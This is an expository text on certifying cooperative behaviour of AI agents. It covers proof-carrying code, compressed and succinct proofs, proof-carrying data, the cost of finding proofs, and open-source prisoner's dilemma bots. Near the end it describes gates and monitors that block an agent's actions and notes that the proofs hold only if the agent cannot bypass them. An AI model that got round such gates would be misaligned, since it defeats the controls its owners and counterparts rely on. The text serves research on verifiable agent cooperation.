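Much of an ordinary proof is repetition. In the notation that Necula used, each step spells out the formulas it applies to, so a proof that F implies "F and F" contains six copies of F, although the statement contains only three. Necula calculates that for a statement joining n copies of F with "and", the proof has between about n log n and n²/2 copies, or about 10,000 to 500,000 when n is 1,000. The proof can leave these copies out, and the checker can fill them in from the statement, which it already has. Wu and colleagues report that with this change, proofs were about four times as large as the programs.

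In 2001, Necula and Rahul replaced the proof with a string of bits called an oracle. The checker becomes a simple theorem prover that works backward from the statement, using the oracle to choose between rules. For example, if the checker has to show that a memory cell is readable, and four of its rules have a conclusion of this form, two bits are enough to identify the right one. If only one rule fits, it needs no bits, so routine reasoning takes up almost no space. A wrong oracle does no harm because it only leads the checker to a dead end. DUPOC without a supplied proof is the extreme case, in which the oracle is empty and the consumer does all the searching.

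For proofs that machine code compiled from Java respects Java's types, the oracles averaged 12% of the size of the code and were 30 times smaller than earlier proofs. *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) reports a similar figure, 15%, and that the method handled programs of up to 100,000 lines. Wu and colleagues point out that such figures exclude a file of type information that the producer must also send.

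Compression makes the certificate smaller relative to the code, but the certificate still grows with the code, and the checker still has to read all of it. Compression also adds to what the consumer must trust. By Wu and colleagues' count, the trusted base of the oracle system was about 26,000 lines, 23,000 of them in the generator. It included typing rules taken as axioms, one of which other researchers had found to be unsound. An earlier prototype by Wu's group needed fewer than 2,700 trusted lines, but its proofs could be 1,000 times as large as the program.

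The solution separates the rules from the programs. The producer first sends its rules, with a proof that each is sound, and the consumer checks these once. After that, each program needs only a short hint about how to apply the rules. This added 366 lines to the trusted base. Agents that meet many counterparts could likewise check a shared set of rules once, then accept short certificates that use them.

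### Proving only part of the program

A certificate can also be small because it covers only a small part of the program. The Linux kernel still accepts small programs from users, now written in a language called eBPF, and analyses each one before running it. The analysis is fast but coarse, so it rejects some safe programs. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposes that the kernel require a proof only where its own analysis fails.

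Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) give an example in *Keel*. A program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, and the second starts at position u and has at most 800 − u bytes. The kernel records that u and 800 − u each lie between 0 and 800, but it doesn't track how they are related. It therefore calculates that the second record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. The certificate that proves the missing fact, u + (800 − u) = 800, has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, most of them used for converting between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

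The size of such a certificate depends on how hard the missing fact is to prove, not on how long the program is. Sun's proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes. The checker reads a proof once from start to finish, and took about three seconds for the largest. With these proofs, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected.

A consumer also needs protection against certificates designed to waste its time. Cai and colleagues' checker limits its time and memory in proportion to the size of its input, and rejects any certificate that would exceed those limits. Cai and colleagues proved in Lean that the checker always stops within them. With a guarantee like this, an agent can work out in advance how long the worst certificate of L characters will take to check, and choose L accordingly. At the speed of Sun's checker, a million characters would take about a third of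 a second.

The part of an agent that needs a proof can be a tiny fraction of the whole. Bob's proof of F(B) leaves out the language model that his program falls back on, so the proof's length doesn't depend on the model's size. The same is true of an agent whose relevant actions all pass through a gate, a small component that blocks any action that breaks a rule. This works only if the code that the proof leaves out can't alter or bypass the code it covers.

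### Succinct proofs

If the property depends on a large computation as a whole, no small part of the computation is enough to certify it. A succinct proof is a cryptographic proof that is far shorter than the computation it certifies and far faster to check than the computation is to run. It can certify any computation, including a run of an ordinary proof checker.

For example, suppose the producer starts with 3 and squares it three times, keeping only the remainder after division by 97 each time, and gets 62. The producer wants to convince the consumer that this result is correct without the consumer repeating the calculation. All the arithmetic below also keeps only remainders after division by 97.

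1. The producer records the value at each step: 3, 9, 81, 62.
2. It finds the polynomial T of degree at most 3 that passes through these values, so that T(1) = 3, T(2) = 9, T(3) = 81 and T(4) = 62. This is T(x) = 3 + 6(x − 1) + 33(x − 1)(x − 2) − 10(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).
3. The rule that each value is the square of the one before becomes a constraint: T(x + 1) − T(x)² must be 0 at x = 1, 2 and 3. A polynomial is 0 at these points exactly when it is a multiple of Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). The calculation is therefore correct exactly when there is a polynomial Q for which T(x + 1) − T(x)² = Q(x)Z(x). The producer finds Q by division.
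4. The producer commits to T and Q by sending a short digest, which prevents it from changing them later.
5. The consumer picks a random number r from 0 to 96, asks for T(r), T(r + 1) and Q(r), and checks the equation at r. For r = 10 the values are 12, 4 and 59. The left side is 4 − 12² = −140 and the right side is 59 × 504 = 29,736. Both leave a remainder of 54, so the check succeeds.
6. The consumer also asks for T(1) and T(4), to confirm that the calculation started at 3 and ended at 62.

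Suppose the producer claims that the result is 63. Its polynomial has to pass through 63 at x = 4, which breaks the constraint at x = 3, so no Q makes the two sides equal everywhere. The producer can still commit to some Q and hope that the consumer picks an r where the two sides agree. But the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 6, so they agree at no more than 6 points. The consumer will therefore detect the false claim for at least 91 of the 97 possible choices of r. Real systems use far more than 97 numbers. With 2^128, a false claim about a billion steps would pass this check with probability less than one in 10^29.

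Random checks work because an error in one value changes the polynomial at almost every point. If an ordinary proof has one wrong line in a million, a reader who samples a few lines will almost certainly miss it. But changing the last value from 62 to 63 gives a polynomial that differs from T at at least 94 of the 97 points, so almost any sample reveals the change. This is true only when the degree is low, so the commitment must also guarantee that the producer's polynomials have low degree.

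Other computations need more constraints. The equation b(b − 1) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1. A branch between two results u and v can then be written as bu + (1 − b)v, which equals u when b is 1 and v when b is 0. Enough such equations can describe every instruction of a processor, and therefore any program it can run. The consumer would lose the benefit if it had to multiply out Z(r) factor by factor for a billion steps. Real systems place the values at special points where Z has a short formula, so the consumer can compute Z(r) with about thirty multiplications.

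The theoretical basis is the probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and others proved in 1992. It applies to any statement with a proof that an ordinary checker can verify in polynomial time. A producer can rewrite such a proof in a format that is at most polynomially longer and that a consumer can check by reading a fixed number of bits at random positions, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and if the statement is false, any supposed proof fails with a probability of at least one half. Repeating the check 100 times reduces the chance of missing a false statement to less than one in 10^30.

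The rewritten proof is longer than the original, so instead of sending all of it, the producer sends a digest and then reveals only the bits that the consumer asks for, with a few more digests to show that those bits belong to the committed proof. To make a certificate that the consumer can check without sending any requests, the producer calculates the random positions of the bits to reveal from the digest itself. It can't choose convenient positions, because any change to the proof changes the digest and therefore the positions.

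### What succinct proofs cost

In a widely used system that Jens Groth published in 2016, a proof is three points on an elliptic curve. With a common choice of curve, the proof takes up 192 bytes, whatever the size of the computation, and checking it takes a few milliseconds. Proofs in systems that rely only on digests are larger, often tens or hundreds of kilobytes.

*Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2026) describes the time needed to check a proof as nearly constant, because it grows with the public inputs and not with the computation. The paper discusses Ethereum, a blockchain on which each participating machine, or validator, currently re-executes every block of transactions. The system can therefore go no faster than the slowest machine meant to take part, which at present has two processor cores and a 10-megabit connection. Under a planned change,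 specialists would execute the blocks and prove the results, and validators would check only the proofs. Producing the proofs takes enough work that doing it as fast as blocks arrive is still a near-term goal.

If the public inputs include an agent's full code, the consumer still has to read all of it. The certified statement can instead refer to the code by its digest, but then the consumer has to know that the digest belongs to the agent that will actually run.

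Sun's largest certificate is 8.4 megabytes, and checking it line by line takes about 3 seconds. The producer could instead send a succinct proof that it has a certificate for this condition and that the checker accepts it. Suppose this proof is 192 bytes, takes 5 milliseconds to check, and takes 100,000 times as long to produce as running the checker on the certificate. The factor of 100,000 is only an assumption, since it varies widely between systems and computations.

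| | Line-by-line proof | Succinct proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of certificate** | 8.4 megabytes | 192 bytes |
| **Each consumer's check** | 3 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| **Producer's extra work** | none | 300,000 seconds |
| **Total work with one consumer** | 3 seconds | 300,000 seconds |
| **Total work with a million consumers** | 3,000,000 seconds | 305,000 seconds |

A succinct proof makes each consumer's check 600 times faster, but the producer has to do three and a half days of computing on top of finding the original proof. Total computing time falls only if more than about 100,000 consumers check the certificate. A reusable certificate, such as Alice's proof of F(A), could have that many consumers. A succinct proof may still be worthwhile for a single consumer with little computing power or little time, if someone is willing to pay for the producer's computing.

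For small certificates, a succinct proof doesn't save the consumer time. At the speed of Sun's checker, the 852-byte certificate for the two records would take about 0.3 milliseconds to check, compared with the 5 milliseconds assumed for a succinct proof. By the same estimate, a line-by-line proof is faster to check up to about 14 kilobytes.

Succinct proofs also have a weaker form of soundness. The checker would accept some strings as proofs of false statements, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. That is enough for Reciprocator, which only checks a string that someone else had to find. DUPOC as originally defined searches every string up to the length limit, so it would eventually find a false proof. An agent that searches exhaustively needs an ordinary proof system, in which no false statement has a proof.

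### Proof-carrying data

Agents often act on information that has passed through several other agents. A buyer's agent, for example, might rely on a price that one agent calculated from another's forecast. *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (Chiesa and Tromer, 2010) proposed attaching to each message in such a chain a proof that the message and everything leading up to it followed a given rule.

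In their basic example, Alice does a large computation to find y = F(x) (F here is any function, not the property from the previous section). She publishes y with a proof that it is correct. Bob later finds it, calculates z = G(y), and wants to convince others that z = G(F(x)). Instead of repeating Alice's calculation, he proves that he applied G correctly to y and that he had a proof of y = F(x) which the checker accepted. Bob's proof therefore has to cover the checker's run on Alice's proof, but this adds little because checking a succinct proof is quick. The size of Bob's proof barely depends on how much work Alice did, and the next agent in the chain can build on his proof in the same way. With line-by-line proofs, each message would have to include all the proofs before it.

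The rule can be any test that a computer can quickly apply to each step. For example, it could require every agent in the chain to leave confidential data out of its message. Chiesa and Tromer note that the rule can also require each message to come from a program with its own proof-carrying-code certificate. This requirement combines a proof about the program with a proof about its output.

Because succinct proofs have weaker soundness, an acceptable proof of Alice's claim that y = F(x) may exist even if the claim is false. Bob's proof therefore has to show that whoever made it could also have produced an acceptable proof of Alice's claim with about the same effort. To achieve this, Chiesa and Tromer give each producer access to a signature card, which is trusted hardware that adds random bits to its input and signs the result. The consumer doesn't need a card but has to trust the cards'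 manufacturer.

Proof-carrying data lets one certificate prove that another is valid without containing it, and a chain of such proofs can be any length. But two agents still can't certify their cooperation by each proving the other's certificate valid because, as with digests, each would need the other's certificate before it could make its own.

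## Who pays for finding the proof

Before anyone can check a certificate, someone has to find the proof in it. DUPOC searches through every string of at most k characters, which takes time exponential in k. With fifty symbols and a machine that tests a billion strings per second, trying every string of up to ten characters would take about three years, and trying every string of up to twenty would take about 300 quadrillion years. Checking a proof takes time roughly proportional to its length, so a twenty-character proof takes only about twice as long to check as a ten-character one.

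Whether any method could find short proofs quickly in every case is essentially the P versus NP problem, which is still unsolved.

Nobody has worked out how large k must be for even two copies of DUPOC to cooperate. The bounded Löb theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific agents, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Until someone has such numbers, an agent's owner can't know how much computation to set aside for the search.

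### Four ways to get a proof

| | Who does the work | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The consumer searches** | Every consumer | For each new opponent | Consumers repeat each other's work, and most searches are too long to finish |
| **The producer supplies the proof** | The producer | Once per agent, if the certificate is general | A producer with few deals may not recover the cost |
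| **A compiler writes the proof** | Mostly the compiler's author | Once, plus a little work for each program | It covers only the properties the compiler was built for |
| **A third party finds it for a fee** | A specialist | For each request | The proof may not arrive in time |

The producer can usually find a proof more easily than the consumer because it knows why its agent behaves as it does. A certifying compiler translates a program into machine code and, as it does so, produces a proof that the code has some property. It can do this because it generates the machine instructions and can identify, for example, which test keeps each memory access in bounds. Necula and Lee built such a compiler in the 1990s for a safe subset of C.

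A similar compiler could produce certificates for property F, the property of cooperating with anyone who has a valid proof of F. It would take Bob's program, put Reciprocator's check in front of it, and fill in a template proof that the check runs first and works. The compiler's author would have to develop the template once, and Bob would have almost no work to do.

*Lean-Verified Handshake* saves work in a similar way. It routes every agent through a shared wrapper that binds the agent to the action it declares, so one proof about the wrapper covers all agents, including language models whose workings nobody can read. The proof shows that declaring "cooperate" is never worse than declaring "defect" and is sometimes better. It applies to stag hunts, games in which cooperating is the best response to a cooperator but is risky if the other side might defect. The prisoner's dilemma is harder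 because defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

### When a certificate pays for itself

Suppose Alice can buy a general certificate for her agent. Finding the proof costs c, and checking the other side's certificate costs her v at each encounter. With certificates on both sides, both cooperate and she gets R, the reward for mutual cooperation. Without one, both defect and she gets P, the punishment. After n encounters her totals are:

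```
with a certificate:      n(R − v) − c
without a certificate:   nP

The certificate pays when   n > c / (R − P − v)
```

If c is 500, v is 0.01, and the payoffs are the standard R = 3 and P = 1, Alice gains from the certificate when n exceeds 500/1.99, or about 251.3, so she needs at least 252 encounters. Checking hardly matters here, since setting v to zero would lower that number only to 251.

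The calculation applies only if everyone Alice meets already has a certificate. If only one in ten does, she gains 1.99 in a tenth of her encounters and needs 2,513 encounters in total to break even. If nobody else has one, she never breaks even. Each company may therefore wait for others to go first, even though all of them would gain if they adopted certificates together.

The calculation also assumes that both agents would defect without a certificate. Contracts, courts and reputations often make cooperation between companies safe enough. If they already produce mutual cooperation in 90% of Alice's encounters, a certificate that secures the other 10% breaks even only after 2,632 encounters. Certificates are most valuable where other safeguards are weak, for example between agents whose owners are anonymous or in different countries.

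### When the proof has to be redone

If Alice needs a separate proof for each counterparty and each proof costs 500, she must meet the same counterparty at least 252 times to recover the cost. If she uses a proof for only one deal, it must cost less than 1.99 to be worthwhile.

Alice can often reuse part of the work. Suppose she pays 500 once to prove general facts about her agent, then 1 to adapt the proof to each counterparty, and she meets each counterparty only once. Her gain per encounter falls from 1.99 to 0.99, so she breaks even after 506 encounters instead of 252. If the adaptation cost 2, she would lose 0.01 on every encounter.

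Updates cause a similar problem, because a certificate describes one version of the code. Suppose Alice updates her agent every week and has 100 encounters a week, worth a total of 199 points to her. She would lose points if she needed a new 500-point proof every week. If she can instead repair the old proof for 50 points each week, she comes out ahead in the fourth week.

An agent's design therefore affects how much work it takes to keep its certificates up to date. Bob's proof of F(B), for example, does not depend on how his language model behaves. When he replaces the model, the certified statement changes because it refers to the new code, but the reasoning stays the same and a script can write out the new proof. If the proof did depend on the model's behavior, each update could require finding a new proof from scratch.

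### Automated proof search

AI systems that find proofs could make certificates much easier to produce. If c fell from 500 to 5, Alice's general certificate would be worthwhile after three encounters. If c fell below 1.99, even a proof for a single deal would be worthwhile.

Two related projects have tried automated proving on programs like DUPOC, using Lean to check the results. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, covers nine programs. The researchers first proved by hand the outcomes of all 45 possible pairings, including each program against its own copy. They then built a pipeline of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a Lean-checked theorem. The pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes on its own.

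That is a high success rate, but people had already shown that all 45 theorems were provable, and the pipeline could build on their library. A producer with a new agent doesn't know in advance whether a proof exists.

Everyone who worked on that project also contributed to the larger one by Duclaux and colleagues, which covers twelve programs and 78 pairings. It settles 69 of the pairings and shows what the other nine depend on. The formalization has about 159,000 lines of Lean and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, theorems and overall structure, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

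Nobody has to trust those agents. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in his 2026 talk *Lean* that users need to trust only the kernel, the small program that checks the final proof. Readers of Duclaux and colleagues' work must also check that the theorems mean what they seem to mean. The researchers identify ten definitions to read for this, on top of an existing library of logic.

About 96,000 of the lines replace an assumption in earlier work with a proof. In the Löb argument, anyone who has a proof can also prove that it exists, and the bounded version needs a limit on the length of this second proof. Critch and colleagues assumed that the second proof's length grows in proportion to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs much shorter than k.

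The formalization also exposed a mistake about DIMCID, a program described by Critch and colleagues. DIMCID searches for a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. Critch and colleagues wrongly claimed that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If DIMCID found such a proof, it would defect, and the sentence would then be true because its "if" part would be false. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against everyone once its proof-length limit k is large enough. Experts can misjudge even a program of a few lines, which is a reason to have a machine check any claim that an agent cooperates.

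These results are encouraging about AI provers, but they are weaker evidence about the cost of certifying a commercial agent. The programs are tiny, and the researchers wrote them in a miniature language designed for proofs. An agent that negotiates contracts has far more code, and someone must write down precisely what that code is supposed to do before a prover can start.

### Proofs that no proof exists

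The nine pairings are open because, in each, one program's action depends on whether it can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search fails.

One example is CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DUPOC the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. That requires showing that no string of up to k characters proves that DUPOC's code is CUPOD's.

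Checking all the strings one by one would make the proof exponentially long. A shorter proof would need a general reason why the search must fail. But any such proof also implies that the proof system has no short contradiction, because a system with a contradiction can prove anything, including that DUPOC is CUPOD. Any proof that the system has no contradiction within n characters must have at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε greater than 0. Logicians don't know whether about n characters are enough. If DUPOC's proof fits within k, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

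Duclaux and colleagues use another program, here called AntiBot, to show that some failed searches have no proof of their failure within the same length limit. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. A successful search would make the proved statement false, so if the logic is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof within the limit. A proof that the search fails would also prove this statement, so it can't fit within the limit either.

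PrudentBot refuses to cooperate with unconditional cooperators. Duclaux and colleagues constructed the version with limited computation that Critch and colleagues had asked about. Whether this version cooperates with DUPOC, or even with its own copy, depends on the same open question about proof length. If the required proofs are too long for its computation limit, it defects against both.

Raising the limit for one of the two programs may help, since the proof that a search fails only has to fit within the limit of the program that needs it. Producers can also avoid the problem by designing an agent that cooperates because some check succeeds, which is usually much easier to certify than one that cooperates because a search finds nothing. Reciprocator, for example, cooperates only after its check succeeds.

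### Parties that can't afford a proof

Large companies can spread the cost of a proof over more deals. Over 10,000 encounters, a 500-point proof costs 0.05 per encounter, well below the gain of 1.99. Over 100 encounters, it costs 5 per encounter, which is more than the gain. If companies needed certificates to do business, the requirement would favour those that were already large.

The other side of a deal also gains from the certificate, so it may help pay. Suppose Bob expects 150 encounters, all with Alice. His gain is 298.50, too little to cover the proof, but their combined gain is 597. If Alice contributes at least 201.50, the proof is worth buying for both. They still have to agree on how to split the cost, and Bob may understate what he can afford.

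Shared libraries of proofs reduce the cost for everyone. Suppose a library costs 10,000 to build and cuts the cost of a certificate from 500 to 100 for each of 100 producers. Together they save 40,000, but each saves only 400, which is too little to justify building the library alone, and each would prefer to use one that someone else paid for.

People do contribute to such libraries. According to de Moura (2025), Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, had over 500 contributors and 1.8 million lines. He quotes one contributor who was investing time so that later users could benefit. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar library for computer science and verified code, with backing from researchers at Amazon and Google DeepMind.

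Certificates also give a company a selfish reason to share its proofs, because it can safely cooperate with every agent that uses them. If Alice's library brings in 100 new counterparties and she meets each of them 60 times, she gains 11,940, which is more than the 10,000 she spent, even if nobody else contributes.

A small company could also run a certified agent that someone else has published. Its counterparties would then need no new proof, as long as they could tell which agent they were facing. Duclaux and colleagues studied the case where programs are uncertain which opponent they face. Each program receives a list of possible opponents and the probability of each. A modified DUPOC adds up the probabilities of the opponents it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold.

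In experiments with eight programs, the researchers measured transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. With a caution level of 80%, all equilibria were mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 50%, cooperation required removing only 14% of the uncertainty if the information concerned the programs' behaviour, or 7% if it concerned their code. Programs that demanded certainty cooperated only when they could identify their opponent exactly.

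The exact thresholds depend on the chosen programs and payoffs. The modified DUPOC lacks the original's guarantee, since the opponent may be one of the programs that defect. If players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, cooperation stops being an equilibrium.

### Auctions that prove their own rules

Some businesses deal with so many agents that producing a proof is clearly worthwhile. An auction house, for example, may have thousands of bidding agents, each of which would have to analyse its rules without a proof. Bai, Tadjouddine and Guo (2014), in *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions*, propose that the auction house prove a property of the auction once and let bidders check the proof. A bidding agent downloads the rules and the certificate, runs a checker, and then decides whether to join and how to bid.

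Their main example is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. You can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to you. Suppose it is worth 100. If the highest rival bid is 80, bidding 100 wins the item for 80, and bidding 90 would also win it for 80. If the highest rival bid is 120, bidding 130 would win, but at a loss of 20. Members of the group had earlier proved this property in Coq, a proof language similar to Lean.

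An agent that has checked the proof doesn't need to model its rivals or calculate a bidding strategy. This saves every bidder time and may attract more bidders, so the auction house has a reason to pay for finding the proof.

The certificate doesn't cover every risk. The operator could wait for your bid of 100, invent a rival bid of 99, and charge you 99 instead of 80. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that rival bids are independent of yours. Bai and colleagues list the absence of fictitious bids and collusion among the more challenging properties to check. They also still had to prove that their translation of the published rules into Coq preserves the rules' meaning.

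### Paying someone else to find the proof

A producer or consumer can also publish a certified statement and offer a reward for a proof of it. They don't need to know or trust the finder, because the checker verifies the proof. Someone else could copy a submitted proof and claim the reward, but the finder can prevent this by first publishing a digest of the proof together with their own name.

The buyer also risks getting no proof. Bahrani and colleagues study this problem for blockchains, where a missing proof can stop the system. A specialist may switch off its machines, perhaps because someone has bribed it. Asking many specialists is safer but costs more.

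Suppose each specialist independently has a 50% chance of being honest, and a proof costs 1. If the buyer asks ten specialists, the chance that none is honest is about one in a thousand. With twenty, it is about one in a million. So if a missing proof would cost the buyer a million instead of a thousand, the buyer needs only twice as many specialists to keep the expected loss at about 1.

Bahrani and colleagues find the same logarithmic growth for the best scheme. They recommend choosing one specialist at random to produce the proof and asking several backups to produce it with some probability. This costs at most one proof more than the best scheme. Requiring specialists to put down a deposit that they lose if they fail to deliver can reduce the cost much further.

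These results matter most when the buyer needs a proof urgently, as they would for a single deal. A buyer who wants a reusable certificate can usually wait and ask another specialist.

In *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts*, Carré, Gabriel and colleagues (2021) designed SPRIG, a protocol in which people write out only the parts of a mathematical proof that others dispute. An author posts an outline and puts down a stake. Anyone who doubts a step can put up money to demand details, and the author must then break that step into smaller ones. If the dispute continues, it eventually reaches steps that a computer can check. The fees, stakes and bounties discourage authors from posting faulty proofs and sceptics from asking about trivial details.

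This can save a lot of work. If every step breaks into ten smaller ones over six levels, the full proof has a million smallest steps, but a dispute about one of them requires the author to write out only sixty statements.

For agents, though, an undisputed outline is weaker than a certificate. The proof may be correct, or nobody may have thought it worth their money to look for a mistake. DUPOC and Reciprocator would still need the full proof. SPRIG fits better where the stakes are modest and there is time for objections.

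### Worthless certificates

An attacker can waste a consumer's time by sending invalid certificates. If each takes a third of a second to check, ten a second would keep more than three processors busy. The attacker doesn't have to search for proofs to do this. It can change the last line of a valid certificate, and the checker will find the mistake only at the end.

With v = 0.01 and a gain of 2 from mutual cooperation, checking 199 worthless certificates for each valid one would cancel the consumer's gain. An attacker on a public network could easily send more than that.

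The previous section's limits on certificate length and checking time cap the damage from each certificate, but not the number of certificates. A consumer can choose to accept only one per encounter and remember the digests of those it has checked. Remembering digests also helps honest producers, because a consumer that meets the same agent again doesn't have to repeat the check.

An attacker can still invent new identities and send a different certificate from each. The consumer can therefore require a deposit of 0.01 with each certificate, refunded if the check succeeds, so that the attacker pays for the time it wastes and honest producers lose nothing. A neutral party should hold the deposit and run the checker, since otherwise the consumer could keep the money by claiming that a valid certificate had failed.

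Honest producers can also make consumers spend unnecessary time checking proofs. A producer that doesn't pay for checking has little reason to shorten its proof, even if an hour of its own work would save thousands of consumers a second each. A consumer can set a lower length limit, though this may exclude agents that need long proofs. It can also charge by the character and let the producer decide whether a shorter proof is worth the effort.

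## Which kinds of cooperative behaviour can be certified

A producer must choose which property of an agent to prove. "This agent cooperates" could mean that it stays within a budget, that it never cheats first, or that it looks after the other side's interests. The first is far easier to prove than the last, and for some programs no proof exists.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever defects, rather than how its code is written. A simple search can still check whether the code contains the word "defect".

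Suppose Carol claims to have such an algorithm for the property "cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates". She could then find out whether any program P ever finishes by writing this agent:

```
Agent, given the opponent's code:
    run P
    cooperate
```

If P finishes, the agent cooperates. If P runs forever, the agent never reaches its second line. Carol's algorithm would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. The same argument works for other behavioural properties. Carol replaces "cooperate" with the code of a program that has the property. (If a program that runs forever already has the property, she uses the opposite property instead.)

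So some agents have no certificate that they cooperate and none that they don't. If every agent had one or the other, Carol could find it by trying all strings in order. That search would decide whether any given agent cooperates, which no algorithm can do.

The theorem is a problem for a consumer that has to analyse whatever program arrives, but the producer still has several options. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program, such as one that always cooperates, and to use methods that sometimes fail to give an answer. Necula describes a version of proof-carrying code with about 150 proof rules, based on Java's type system. A program with a proof under these rules can't misuse memory. Some harmless programs have no such proof, so programmers have to rewrite them.

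Finally, the theorem depends on programs that may run forever. If an agent always stops within an hour and accepts at most 1,000 characters, someone could in principle test every input. With fifty symbols there are about 10^1,699 possible inputs, too many to test in practice, so the agent's maker has to design it with a proof in mind.

### Five properties, from easiest to hardest

| Property | Certified statement |
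|---|---|
| **Spending and disclosure limits** | At every moment, spent ≤ 2000 and recipients ⊆ {consulate} |
| **Never defecting first** | For every round t, if the agent defects in round t, the other side defected in some round s < t |
| **Answering a certified cooperator with cooperation** | F(x): for every program r and string s, if s is a valid proof of F(r), then x, given r and s, cooperates |
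| **Finishing in time** | For every input of at most n characters, the agent chooses an action within T steps |
| **Acting in the other's interest** | For every situation w and every available action a, U(w, the agent's action) ≥ U(w, a), where U measures how good the result is for the other side |

The limits in the first row come from a travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues use as an example. A travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros of a family's money, including fees, and may send a passport only to the consulate. The proof needs only a running total and a list of recipients, which each action changes in a known way. It doesn't need to cover why the agent prefers one hotel to another.

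Never defecting first also requires a record of what the other side did, and both sides have to agree on what counts as defecting. The prisoner's dilemma defines defection, but in a supply contract someone has to specify whether a delivery two hours late counts.

The third property is F from the earlier construction. A proof that an agent has F can ignore everything the agent does when it receives no valid certificate. Finishing in time is harder to prove because the proof must cover every input. For example, Bob's program consults a language model when its opponent has no certificate. The program can have property F however long the model takes, but it finishes in time only if the model does too.

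Acting in the other's interest is the hardest behaviour to certify, because the proof needs a formula, U, for what the other party wants. If Bob only wants the cheapest of ten offers, a proof needs just nine comparisons. But Bob also cares about quality, privacy and his reputation, and he has no formula that combines them. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", such as a fixed AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its ratings as true. A certificate can then prove that the expert rated the hotel at least 7 out of 10, but not that the family will like it.

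### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977. An agent breaks a safety property at a definite moment and can't undo the violation later. There is no such moment for a liveness property, because an agent that promised to pay eventually and hasn't paid after a year may still pay tomorrow.

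An agent can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. A supplier that ships nothing never ships faulty goods, and an agent that freezes before its first move never defects first. Cooperation usually requires an action, so a counterpart also needs a liveness property. When DUPOC searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, the proof must show both that the opponent doesn't defect and that it finishes and chooses "cooperate".

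Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove safety, the producer finds an invariant and shows that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, it usually finds a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever. For example, if two agents negotiating a price start 200 euros apart and the rules require them to narrow the gap by at least one euro each round, the negotiation ends within 200 rounds. Without such a rule, they could exchange offers indefinitely.

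A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If Alice promises to ship within 30 days and hasn't done so by the end of day 30, she has broken her promise, even if she ships later. The version with a deadline is more useful to Bob, who can't plan around "eventually", but it is harder to prove because Alice has to bound how long every step takes. If a step is out of her control, such as a bank approving the payment, she can certify only a conditional promise, such as shipping within 30 days if the bank responds within five.

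Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program and stop it. A gate can enforce more if it can act when the program doesn't.

### A gate for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Alice's strategy is a neural network with billions of parameters, and it plays the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds against the same opponent. She can't prove much about the network, so she passes its moves through this gate:

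```
provoked = false
in each round:
    ask the strategy for a move and wait at most one second
    if provoked is true and the strategy answered "defect":
        play "defect"
    otherwise:
        play "cooperate"
    if the opponent defected in this round:
        provoked = true
```

The certified statement is that, for every strategy and opponent, the gate plays "defect" in a round only if the opponent defected in an earlier round. The proof uses the invariant that if `provoked` is true at the start of a round, the opponent has already defected.

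1. The invariant holds at the start of the first round, because `provoked` is false.
2. If it holds at the start of one round, it holds at the start of the next. The gate sets `provoked` to true only when the opponent has just defected, and by the next round that defection is in the past.
3. The gate plays "defect" only if `provoked` is true. By the invariant, the opponent has then defected in an earlier round.

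The proof doesn't depend on how the strategy works, so the size of Alice's network doesn't matter. Alice can also prove the liveness property, because the gate cooperates if the strategy doesn't answer within a second and so makes a move in every round. Both proofs assume that the strategy can't change `provoked`, stop the timer or bypass the gate.

If Bob's agent also has a gate like this, the two agents cooperate in all ten rounds and earn 30 points each, whatever their strategies are. Each gate lets its agent defect only if the other defected in an earlier round, so neither agent can be the first to defect. This avoids the circularity of the one-shot game because each gate responds to past moves and doesn't have to predict the other agent.

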